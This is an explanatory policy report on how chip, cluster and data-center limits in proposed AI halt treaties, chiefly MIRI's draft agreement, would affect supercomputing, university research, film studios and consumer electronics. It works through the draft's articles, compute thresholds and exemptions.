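# What limits on chips and data centers, used to enforce a long AI halt, would cost science and the wider digital economy

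## Why would an AI halt limit computers at all?

An AI halt is an enforced stop, lasting decades, to the development of more capable general-purpose AI. The main proposals would let existing AI systems keep running. Nobody has tried such a halt, and the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a November 2026 interview with two advocates of a pause. Researchers have nonetheless drafted halts in some detail, and their drafts rely largely on limits to computers, covering how many fast chips an owner may link together, who may make or buy them, and what data centers may do. Similar machines forecast the weather, simulate molecules, draw the images in video games and store people's photographs, so a halt could impose costs well outside AI. The size of those costs depends on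 which machines the rules cover and for how long.

### What a halt is for

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), was modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to prevent the building of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

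Their argument starts from how companies make AI models. A model's behavior comes from billions of internal numbers, called weights, which an automated process sets, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can inspect the weights and say what the system will aim for, edit them to give it a chosen goal, or reliably predict which training run will yield a dangerous system. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) compared continued development to driving toward a cliff edge in fog, and reasoned that drivers who can't see the edge should brake early. The stop has to be global because a superintelligence built in one country would threaten all the others.

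Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only after researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. They grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they plan for decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote a rival plan, told Nautilus he had in mind a pause of perhaps ten years. The length matters here because some of the costs grow with every year the rules stay in force. Scher and colleagues' view of the risk is also contested. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task, and the rest gave lower odds.

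### Why the drafts start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can easily copy them once they are published. Governments have a poor record of suppressing them; the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Inspectors can count them, manufacturers publish their speeds, and whoever holds them can deny other people access.

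Few firms make the chips, too. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates that the American company NVIDIA designs over 90% of data-center GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Scher estimated that about three factories produce the processing parts of all the world's AI chips, but called the claim speculative.

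Large training runs are also easier for inspectors to find, because a building that uses so much power is hard to hide. Training a frontier model, one as capable as the best of its day, takes thousands of chips. A single H100, a common NVIDIA chip, draws about as much electricity as an average home, and 50,000 of them use as much as a fair-sized town. Going significantly beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article by members of the group behind Holliday's plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts if current growth continues.

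Sastry and colleagues think that policing harmful uses of AI while leaving its development alone, as governments do with most products, would fail against the worst risks. A finished model can run on relatively few chips, and thieves or publishers can spread copies worldwide, so the practical time to intervene is earlier, when a developer needs a great many chips to create the model.

This reasoning is strong for large data centers and weaker for small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could find a site with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is a pause enforceable*, researchers ask whether every policy has a breakdown point, a training run so small that no authority could enforce a rule against it. Limits may also become less effective over time, since a chip factory takes three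 to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is short compared with a thirty-year halt. ASML's machines are a more lasting bottleneck because they took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

### How to measure computing power

Any limit on computers needs a unit, and the proposals use two that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, so a total in FLOP measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures speed. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision usual in AI, or roughly 86 billion billion FLOP in a day at full speed.

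The time a training run takes is its total work, in FLOP, divided by the speed of the chips, in FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, busy half the time with a faster, lower-precision kind of arithmetic, would need 7.3 days to complete 10²² FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to complete 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same rate per chip, 16 H100s would need twenty years to complete 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 would need twelve days. A cap on the speed of a cluster, a set of linked chips, can therefore have much the same effect as a ban on large training runs, because an owner who started one would wait years for the result.

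Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits (binary digits) that a computer uses to store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about sixteen significant digits; FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three. A simulation of a storm repeats its calculations over many steps, and rounding errors can pile up along the way, so simulations often need FP64 or FP32. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, tolerate rough numbers. The H100 is far faster at the rough kind, as NVIDIA's specifications show:

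| Precision | H100 speed, trillion operations per second | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 (67 on its matrix units) | Physical simulation |
| FP32 | 67 | Graphics, many simulations |
| FP16 | about 990 | AI training and inference |
| FP8 | about 1,980 | AI inference, some training |

NVIDIA's own table lists figures twice as high for FP16 and FP8 because, according to a footnote in the datasheet, they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros.

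The speed of one chip can vary almost thirtyfold between FP64 and FP16, even without counting FP8. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the American supercomputer Frontier at about 1.7 million trillion FP64 operations per second. Comparing that figure with the H100's FP16 speed makes Frontier look equivalent to 1,700 H100s, but matching its FP64 speed would take about 25,000, even using their matrix units. Rules written in AI units can therefore misjudge a scientific machine by a factor of ten or more, in either direction.

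The proposals now measure computing speed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one H100 at FP16. Under the main draft agreement, any linked set of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents would be a "covered cluster" and would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s.

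AI chips are also useful for other work. A laptop's central processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, while a GPU applies one operation to thousands of numbers at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images and only later found that they suit neural networks. An AI chip adds special units for matrix multiplication, which makes up the bulk of AI arithmetic, but NVIDIA also advertises the H100 for aligning DNA sequences and for a mathematical transform common in scientific simulation. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so their draft relies on a cluster's speed and on whether its owner could set it up for AI, whatever its current use.

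The proposals also rely on a distinction between training, which builds or changes a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, and inference, which runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Chips that share a large training run must constantly exchange their adjustments, whereas groups of chips doing inference hardly need to communicate with each other. Scher suggests slowing the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips, which would make large-scale training very inefficient while allowing inference to continue. Some large simulations would also slow down, such as those of the atmosphere, in which each chip computes one patch and must keep exchanging results with the chips computing neighboring patches.

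### Three kinds of restriction

Hardware caps limit how much computing power may be in one place or go into one task. The covered-cluster rule is the first kind. A training threshold is the second kind, and it sets a total of FLOP above which a training run needs approval or is illegal. The first kind could affect a small animation studio. If 100 gaming cards equal 33 H100s, a studio that links fifty such cards to render a film has slightly more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the draft's definition of AI chips is broad enough to include hardware that people could repurpose for AI.

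Chip controls govern who may make, buy, move or improve advanced chips. The United States already restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as NVIDIA's H200, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. A halt could go much further. Holliday and his co-authors propose ending production of chips capable of training and having factories make inference-only chips instead, some with an approved model built permanently into the circuits. A chip like that could not run a weather simulation, and the group suggests in Mint that internationally governed "scientific preserves" might keep some training-capable chips. Buying a new phone is the everyday activity most exposed to chip controls, because some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips, and limits on better manufacturing could slow the improvement of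 both.

Data-center limits stop or restrict the construction, power supply or use of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run most online services, including family photo backups. Sastry and colleagues observe that most data centers host both AI work and other work, so a limit on a data center affects both unless the authorities can tell them apart, which requires reports on what customers do.

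A halt that limits only hardware would not fully stop AI progress, because better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model. Scher and colleagues therefore add limits on AI research. Without them, the hardware limits would have to tighten year after year until they reached home computers.

### Costs and possible gains

A halt would have both direct and spillover costs. The policy intends to give up more capable AI, such as a better general-purpose chatbot, and the resulting losses are its direct costs. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan forgoes beneficial AI and would burden industry and financial markets. Spillover costs fall on activities the halt does not aim to stop. For example, if a hospital's narrow tumor-detection model waits a year for an inspector's approval, the delay is a spillover cost, even though the model is itself AI.

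The losses also differ in whether they happen once or compound over time. A university that has to move its cluster into a monitored facility pays for the move and loses some weeks of work, after which its researchers log in remotely, as cloud customers already do. Over a thirty-year halt, a month's interruption takes away about 0.3% of the machine time. Slower chip improvement, however, compounds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that chips would improve by 20% a year without a halt and by 10% a year under one. After one year, chips would be 9% better without the halt than under it, which few users would notice. After thirty years, they would be nearly fourteen times better. Inspection fees fall in between, since they recur every year but need not grow.

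The drafts contain both sorts of provision, and their designers have said more about the mild ones. Scher and colleagues expect the monitoring of chip production to have "relatively small spillover effects", because inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by the AI chips' large, fast memory and matrix units. That argument is sound for monitoring, but it does not settle the effects of two other provisions in the same draft, a ban on research into more efficient AI chips and a power to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The effects of those provisions could compound, and how badly depends on how much of ordinary computing relies on the same advances as AI chips.

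Some people outside AI might gain from a halt. AI firms compete with everyone else for chips, electricity and engineers, and one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a single AI company can own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-center AI chips. If large training runs stopped, some of that capacity could go to scientific laboratories, although demand for inference might absorb it first, and chips built for low-precision arithmetic suit only some scientific work. The MIRI draft would leave existing chips in service under supervision, so researchers might rent them more cheaply. The plan described in Mint would phase out older training-capable chips as inference-only ones replaced them, which would remove much of that gain.

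## Which rules in the published proposals reach beyond AI?

Five of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles, IV to VIII, contain nearly all of its restrictions on computers. Some of these rules are too narrow to cover users such as a weather service or a game studio, and would reach them only if the agreement were amended. Others cover these users but let officials exempt them, so the exemption lasts only as long as the officials allow it.

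The officials would work for a Coalition Technical Body, a staff of inspectors and engineers under a Director-General. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the staff, and either country could veto its proposals. If the Director-General thought delay would be a security risk, they could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study, and the version they presented at a 2026 conference kept the same thresholds and chip limit.

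### Training thresholds

Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and lets smaller runs proceed without approval. To get approval, a developer must show the technical body all the training code and data and estimate the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The code may use only techniques on an official whitelist.

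The ban would have covered models that were already public in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the threshold below such models because better algorithms will let a training run of the same size produce a more capable model by the time states sign an agreement.

The draft's wording exempts people who don't train neural networks. It defines a training run as a computation that optimizes an AI's parameters, and parameters as the numbers that govern how information passes through a neural network. An engineer could therefore use 10²⁵ FLOP to simulate air flow over a wing without coming under Article IV.

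Scientists who use neural networks have less protection. The draft's definition of AI covers any system that can learn from experience and improve, which may be too broad, according to its commentary, because the rules are not meant for spellcheckers. The definition also covers a program that finds tumors in X-rays. If training that program takes more than 10²² FLOP, the company that makes it needs the consent of two governments and must let inspectors see patients' scans. The draft limits that access with logging and rules against copying, and its commentary lists health records among the data that inspectors must not leak.

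The proposed agreement would limit post-training, which means further training of a finished model, to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the public can download the weights of many of them. The limit is meant to stop people from upgrading those copies. But the definition also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever the model's size or purpose. Researchers improving an old protein model could use only a tenth of the compute allowed for training a new one from scratch. This looks like an oversight, since the commentary discusses only large models.

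Under Article IV, the technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. A carveout could allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ FLOP or make approval routine in the middle band. These exemptions are discretionary. Either member of the Council can block the Director-General's decision, and Article IV sets no deadline for an answer.

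### The 16-chip limit

Article V applies to hardware rather than to the calculations run on it. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents follows from the training thresholds. The drafters assume FP8 arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. Sixteen H100s would then average about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, enough to pass the threshold for needing approval in about a week and to reach the threshold for a ban in about two years.

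Larger clusters get there much sooner, which is why the draft's schedule has states find them first:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
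| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Article V does not exempt owners who do no AI work. Scher and colleagues deliberately left out such an exemption because they saw no clear line between AI chips and other chips. Their list of examples ends with "every supercomputer".

The definition of a cluster covers more than networked chips. Chips count together if their owner networks them to share work, if the links between separate machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are in the same place. The drafters chose 25 gigabits because home internet connections are slower. One of their examples is three servers of eight H100s each "residing in the same building", with no mention of a cable between them. About fifty high-end gaming cards are enough to exceed the limit. On a literal reading, a gaming café with fifty high-end PCs would therefore be a covered cluster, even if the PCs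 never shared any work. The drafters plainly didn't intend that. They say in their commentary that a few old game consoles would never add up to a violation, which is true for a household but doesn't address the café.

The draft's unit also gives scientific machines a high score because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. One FP64 operation therefore counts as much as four FP16 operations. A machine that performs about 4,000 trillion FP64 operations per second is over the limit, even if it is poorly suited to training neural networks. FP64 speed alone puts the supercomputer Frontier at more than 400 times the limit.

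How the rules affect the owner of a covered cluster depends on the cluster's size. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay in place and in private hands once inspectors have installed cameras and other monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 would generally have to move into a larger monitored building, and their owners would use them over the internet. A treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing for a halt, has the same limit and the same arrangement. Its commentary describes the move as not "overly onerous". That is fair for people who already rent their computing, but a laboratory that feeds data from an instrument directly into a computer beside it has more to lose.

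The draft's deadlines are inconsistent. Article V gives states 120 days to find, list and move every covered cluster, but the appendix on locating chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Universities and small firms are most likely to own small clusters, so it matters to them which deadline states would enforce. The appendix also suggests that governments could buy chips outright or subsidize electricity for owners who move early.

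After a cluster is registered, each state must update its register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone transfers AI chips, even within the country, and the technical body must approve the transfer first. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. These rules would burden a laboratory that swaps failed cards every month. The notice rule has no minimum quantity, so read literally it could apply to mailing one secondhand graphics card. Under the commentary, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An annex would have to settle which reading applies.

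Under one provision, states would avoid housing AI chips alongside other computer hardware, since mixed buildings are harder to inspect. Many ordinary data centers hold both, so operators would have to split them if states enforced the provision. But states would only have to "aim to" keep the hardware separate, and the drafters add that separation may be more trouble than it is worth.

### Making and selling chips

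Article VI would put inspectors in the factories that make AI chips and track each new chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. The proposal's claim of small spillovers holds for this monitoring, since a factory that also makes phone processors would have to do little more than host the inspectors. But a factory where monitoring proved impossible would have to stop making AI chips until inspectors could work there.

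The draft agreement's trade rules also cover chips that aren't made for AI. States may not sell any advanced chip, or the equipment for making it, to a country outside the agreement unless the technical body authorizes and tracks the sale. The draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28-nanometer process or finer. Manufacturers introduced that process around 2011, so the definition covers the main processor of nearly every phone and laptop sold in the past decade. The draft sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips to non-members but no presumption either way for other advanced chips, so officials would control a non-member country's supply of ordinary electronics. It also doesn't settle whether selling a finished phone counts as a transfer of the chips inside it.

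Article VI expressly leaves sales of ordinary advanced chips between members unrestricted, but it's less clear about the machines that make them. A company would need the whole Executive Council's agreement to sell AI chip manufacturing equipment from one member to another. The definition of that equipment covers anything used to make, test or package AI chips, including the lithography machines that print circuits, which phone-chip makers also need. The wording exempts equipment for non-AI chips, but many of the machines could make either kind, so officials would in practice decide whether a new phone-chip factory could open.

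The Council may also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. The stated aim is to allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". These chips typically last a few years, so a tight cap would soon affect everyone who uses them, including the simulation groups and film studios that buy the same GPUs. The draft doesn't reserve a share for them, but it doesn't require a cap either, and a Council that cared about science could set a high one.

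Countries that leave the agreement lose the most. A departing state must give a year's notice, then move its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to Council-approved locations abroad or destroy them. Every supercomputer is a covered cluster, so the country would also lose the machines that forecast its weather. The drafters intended withdrawal to be painful, and they mention tougher measures, such as banning non-members from renting AI chips over the internet.

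### Proving what the machines are doing

Article VII governs how owners may use a covered cluster once inspectors know where it is. Declared non-AI work can continue, subject to checks that include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning a customer's declared job to compare results. The technical body would adjust the checks to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive the site is, so an astronomy cluster should receive lighter treatment than a former frontier AI laboratory. The proposal's explanation of this rule was written with military and intelligence data centers in mind, and it acknowledges that such sites can exceed 16 H100-equivalents without doing any AI work.

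Under the draft's harshest rule, if the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about AI hardware, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep confirming that it stays off. The rule has no exception for hospitals or research machines. It's likely to matter most in the early years, because trustworthy monitoring built into chips doesn't exist yet. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It estimates that developing it will take two to five more years and refitting existing chips one to two. Until then, owners would depend on on-site inspectors, and a shortage of inspectors would leave some machines idle through no fault of their users.

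The technical body may also slow the chips by limiting the bandwidth between them, their computing speed, the speed of their memory and the precision of their arithmetic. These limits would affect some scientists more than others. Disabling the low-precision formats FP8 and FP16 on a university machine would cripple it for training neural networks but leave most physical simulations as fast as before. A cap on bandwidth would slow simulations that split a problem among many chips. The draft contains no instruction to prefer limits that do less harm to science, although its stated purpose of distinguishing permitted from prohibited work would give officials a reason to do so.

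### Research, and what the carve-outs cover

Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across hidden sites, the manufacture of AI-relevant chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each topic as either controlled, so that research could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, so that nobody could fund, publish or teach it.

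The same article has the draft's most generous exemption. It permits and encourages AI research aimed at particular applications, naming medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks, provided the work doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. A biologist designing a program to predict protein shapes doesn't need special permission from the Director-General, because the article already allows such research. Disputes would arise over borderline projects, because some of the most capable scientific models borrow methods from general-purpose AI, and an improvement to one may help the other.

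This exemption covers only the research restriction. It doesn't raise the training thresholds or release any hardware from Articles V to VII. A climate laboratory may design a neural network to imitate its simulation, but it needs approval to train the network with more than 10²² FLOP, and it has to keep its cluster in a monitored building. Scientists who run only the traditional simulation need no approval for any calculation, but the hardware rules still apply to them. The exemptions don't help these scientists because they were written for AI that helps science.

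No exemption covers research on chips. Scher and colleagues hope that the research limits will cause "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", and they may be right about algorithms, since few people outside AI depend on new ways to train language models. The hope is much harder to defend for the manufacturing clause, which covers advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components", because finer transistors and faster memory chips also improve phones and servers. A regulator could read the clause narrowly, because Article VIII opens by restricting only research that would bring superintelligence closer or undermine verification. But a regulator could also argue that any better transistor brings superintelligence closer. The interpretation of this clause matters more to people outside AI than that of any other, because the losses from frozen chip research could compound over decades.

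### Is 16 chips too low?

One objection is that the limit could be looser, because the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, haven't caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s working at FP16 and busy half the time would need nearly 2,000 years to do as much computation, far longer than any planned halt. If regulators wanted a rule-breaker to need fifty years to match the 2025 frontier, and better algorithms cut the required work to a tenth, a limit of about 64 H100s would be enough. Owners of mid-sized clusters, worth up to about $2 million at 2025 prices, would then not have to move their machines or admit inspectors.

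In the draft's defense, it aims to keep people from reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times less than the 2025 frontier. Sixty-four H100s running at FP8 would reach that total in about six months, so a 64-chip limit would make the ban easy to evade. An allowance for one tenfold improvement in algorithms also looks small, because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes little more than two years. For the allowance to last fifty years, the research restrictions would have to prevent nearly all such progress.

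Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous. Anyone who thinks 10²⁴ FLOP is safe should want a higher chip limit, which would also spare more machines that have no part in AI. A higher limit would also be easier to enforce, because the drafters expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is already risky, a limit of 16 chips may be too high, and the commentary discusses a limit of 8. The draft's limit still gives some protection, because 16 chips don't have enough memory to train the largest models, however long they run.

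### How other designs compare

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed banning training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's cap. He would also ban running any AI system faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100s deliver at FP16. Both caps apply only to neural networks, so simulations of any size would be exempt. Few users outside AI would notice the caps, apart from any controls that governments built into chips to enforce them. But the higher training cap would be less safe, since developers could keep building models far larger than MIRI considers tolerable.

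*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah, Raymond Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" for stopping dangerous training runs. It combines tamper-proof FLOP caps and licenses built into chips with tracking of chips and their users, export controls and production limits. How far these rules reach beyond AI depends on whether regulators can reliably recognize training. A counter that only adds up operations can't distinguish a neural network from a galaxy simulation, so a physicist whose chip reached its quota would have to apply for more.

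In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a blunter and much shorter limit. He proposed that governments should be able to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years if the world needed time to prepare for dangerous AI. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a component that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all covered devices or for none, so the signers could not favor anyone or exempt a hospital or a weather center.

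Buterin's cut would remove only 3 to 7% of the machine time on that hardware over a thirty-year halt, but the losses would come all at once. A chemist could postpone simulations for two years, whereas a forecasting service relying on the same machines couldn't postpone tomorrow's forecast.

The most drastic option is to close down the supply chain and scrap existing chips. Scher and colleagues estimated that a country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give others time to intervene. They decided against this option because they think monitoring can work and because the chips are useful. The harm to other users would depend on how much of the supply chain governments dismantled. A ban on new AI chips would gradually deprive scientists and animators of GPUs as the old ones wore out. Closing the factories would also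 end production of the phone and laptop processors made on the same lines.

The MIRI draft lies in the middle of this range. It touches many more machines than Aguirre's caps do, although most of them could keep working, and it preserves far more computing than Buterin's cut or a closed supply chain would. How its rules divide between those that exempt other users outright and those that leave them to officials is as follows:

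| Rule in the MIRI draft | Intended target | Other users reached | Protection for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for training above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ | General-purpose AI models | Makers of large medical, scientific or driving models | Simulations exempt by wording; narrow AI only by officials' carve-out |
| Ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Upgrades to existing powerful models | Researchers updating older narrow models | None specific |
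| Declared facilities for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Hidden AI training | Supercomputing centers, university groups, studios with many GPUs | Smaller clusters exempt by wording; owners keep remote access |
| Moving clusters within 120 days | Unmonitored chips | Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents | Two years for the smallest, if the appendix prevails |
| Separating AI chips from other hardware | Sites that are hard to inspect | Ordinary mixed data centers | Worded as an aim |
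| 14 days' notice and approval for transfers | Smuggling | Anyone who ships, swaps or resells GPUs | Approval presumed for sales between members |
| Possible cap on yearly AI chip output | Stockpiling before a breakout | Scientists, studios and cloud customers who need GPUs | Officials' discretion |
| Export limits on chips of 28 nanometers or finer | AI projects in non-member states | Buyers of phones, laptops and other electronics there | Sales between members exempt by wording; others need permission |
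| Powering off hardware that inspectors can't verify | Secret training | Any user of the affected machines | None once verification fails |
| Limits on bandwidth, speed and precision | Training disguised as permitted work | Large simulations | Officials' choice of setting |
| Restricted research on AI-relevant chips | Faster or easily hidden AI hardware | Eventually, most buyers of computers | Officials' reading of the clause |

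## What would happen to supercomputers and university clusters?

The leading research computers exceed the 16-chip limit hundreds of times over, and a university can exceed it with three servers. The MIRI draft would let most of these machines keep running under supervision, so the loss to science would depend on the conditions that inspectors attach. Short of a shutdown, the condition that would harm large simulations most is a limit on how fast chips may exchange data.

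### Research machines in H100-equivalents

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China, has led the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking of supercomputers since June 2026. TOP500 lists it with 13,789,440 processor cores, and each chip has 304, so the machine contains 45,360 chips. Tom's Hardware reports that one chip performs 240 trillion FP16 operations per second, about a quarter of an H100's speed. Together the chips amount to roughly 11,000 H100-equivalents, or 690 times the limit. They are central processors with added matrix units, not GPUs, so a rule that covered only GPUs would miss LineShine.

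Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened its Lux supercomputer to scientists in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux has over 4,000 AMD GPUs and peaks at 20 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) in FP8. The draft counts an FP8 operation as half an FP16 one, so Lux comes to about 10,100 H100-equivalents. Its FP64 speed of 0.317 exaflops would give only 1,300. The draft doesn't specify which precision to use, but Lux is over the limit either way.

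For machines without a published FP16 speed, the measured FP64 speed gives a minimum. The table uses the speeds in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) for the last four rows:

| Machine | Speed used | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 16-chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, Shenzhen | 10.9 exaflops, FP16 | 11,000 | 690 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 20 exaflops, FP8 | 10,100 | 630 |
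| El Capitan, Livermore, California | 1.81 exaflops, FP64 | at least 7,300 | 460 |
| JUPITER Booster, Jülich, Germany | 1.0 exaflop, FP64 | at least 4,000 | 250 |
| 100th machine on the November 2026 list | 0.023 exaflops, FP64 | at least 92 | 6 |
| 500th machine on the list | 0.0029 exaflops, FP64 | at least 12 | 0.7 |

The last row shows a mismatch between the draft's formula and its examples. About two-fifths of the machines on the list have no GPUs or similar accelerators. The slowest of these could fall below the formula's limit, but the draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer.

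Research machines are still a small part of what inspectors would have to watch. The 500 machines on the Top500 list total about 79,000 H100-equivalents by measured FP64 speed, and would total several times more at low precision. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the research company Epoch AI counts 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest known AI data centers. The two biggest sites alone have 2.1 million.

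### Moving a university cluster

The number of GPUs varies too much between universities to give a typical figure. AI servers usually hold eight GPUs, so a university would cross the limit with its third server of H100s, or with its seventh server of A100s, an older NVIDIA chip about a third as fast. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), puts the price of an H100 at up to £36,000, so the chips in three servers would cost up to about £860,000.

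Single projects often need less. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained a model that diagnoses eye disease on 8 to 16 A100s, at most about five H100-equivalents, for a month. They could keep that many chips anywhere. But a machine room shared by several departments could easily exceed the limit, because chips in one place count together. For example, a campus with 96 H100s in twelve servers would have six times the limit and would probably have to move them to a larger monitored building.

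Most users would notice little after the move. A physicist who submits a job from a laptop and collects the results the next morning doesn't need the machine nearby. DSIT notes that AI training can tolerate delays of more than a tenth of a second between user and computer, and overnight simulations can too.

The exceptions are laboratories that connect a computer to an instrument. A microscope that produces ten terabytes of images a day would need a continuous connection of almost one gigabit per second to send them elsewhere. DSIT also describes a Glasgow chemistry company, Chemify, that trains its models on rented computers but needs machines on site to steer experiments as they run. Such a laboratory could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents beside the instrument and move the rest of its hardware elsewhere. Those 16 would usually be enough, since steering an experiment takes far less computing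 than training a model, but the laboratory would have to pay for two systems instead of one.

Who owns the chips after the move matters more than where they are. A university that still owns its chips keeps its share of the machine time, even if the chips sit in someone else's building. If the government bought the chips, as the draft's appendix suggests it might, researchers would have to apply for time on a public machine. Such machines already have long queues in Britain, where DSIT reports that one public AI cluster was oversubscribed by 350% in a year. But a shared facility can lend out chips that would sit idle on a campus at night, so some groups would get more computing than they have now.

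Computer scientists who study the machines themselves would lose hands-on access, which remote access can't replace. They rewire networks, change the software that controls the chips and measure the effects, and inspectors could hardly allow that in a monitored hall without checking every change. Small test clusters below the limit would remain, but they don't behave like large ones.

### Why simulations need fast links

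Engineers who simulate the air around a wing divide the space into billions of small cells and give each chip a block of them. At each short time step, a chip calculates the new pressure and speed in each of its cells from the old values in that cell and its neighbors. Cells at the edge of a block have neighbors on other chips, so the chips must exchange edge values before they can start the next step. Many programs also add up a quantity across the whole machine at every step, for example to choose how long the next step can safely be, so one slow connection delays every chip.

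AI training also needs fast links between chips, so Scher suggested blocking it by slowing the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through an example with pods of 128 chips. Links inside a pod would run at full speed, while those between pods would carry about one megabit per second instead of 400 gigabits. The example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. A pod helping to train that model with ordinary methods has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. A pod answering users' questions takes in only about 85 kilobytes per second, because text is so compact. Scher and Thiergart set the limit at 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second after allowing a wide margin for training methods that send less data.

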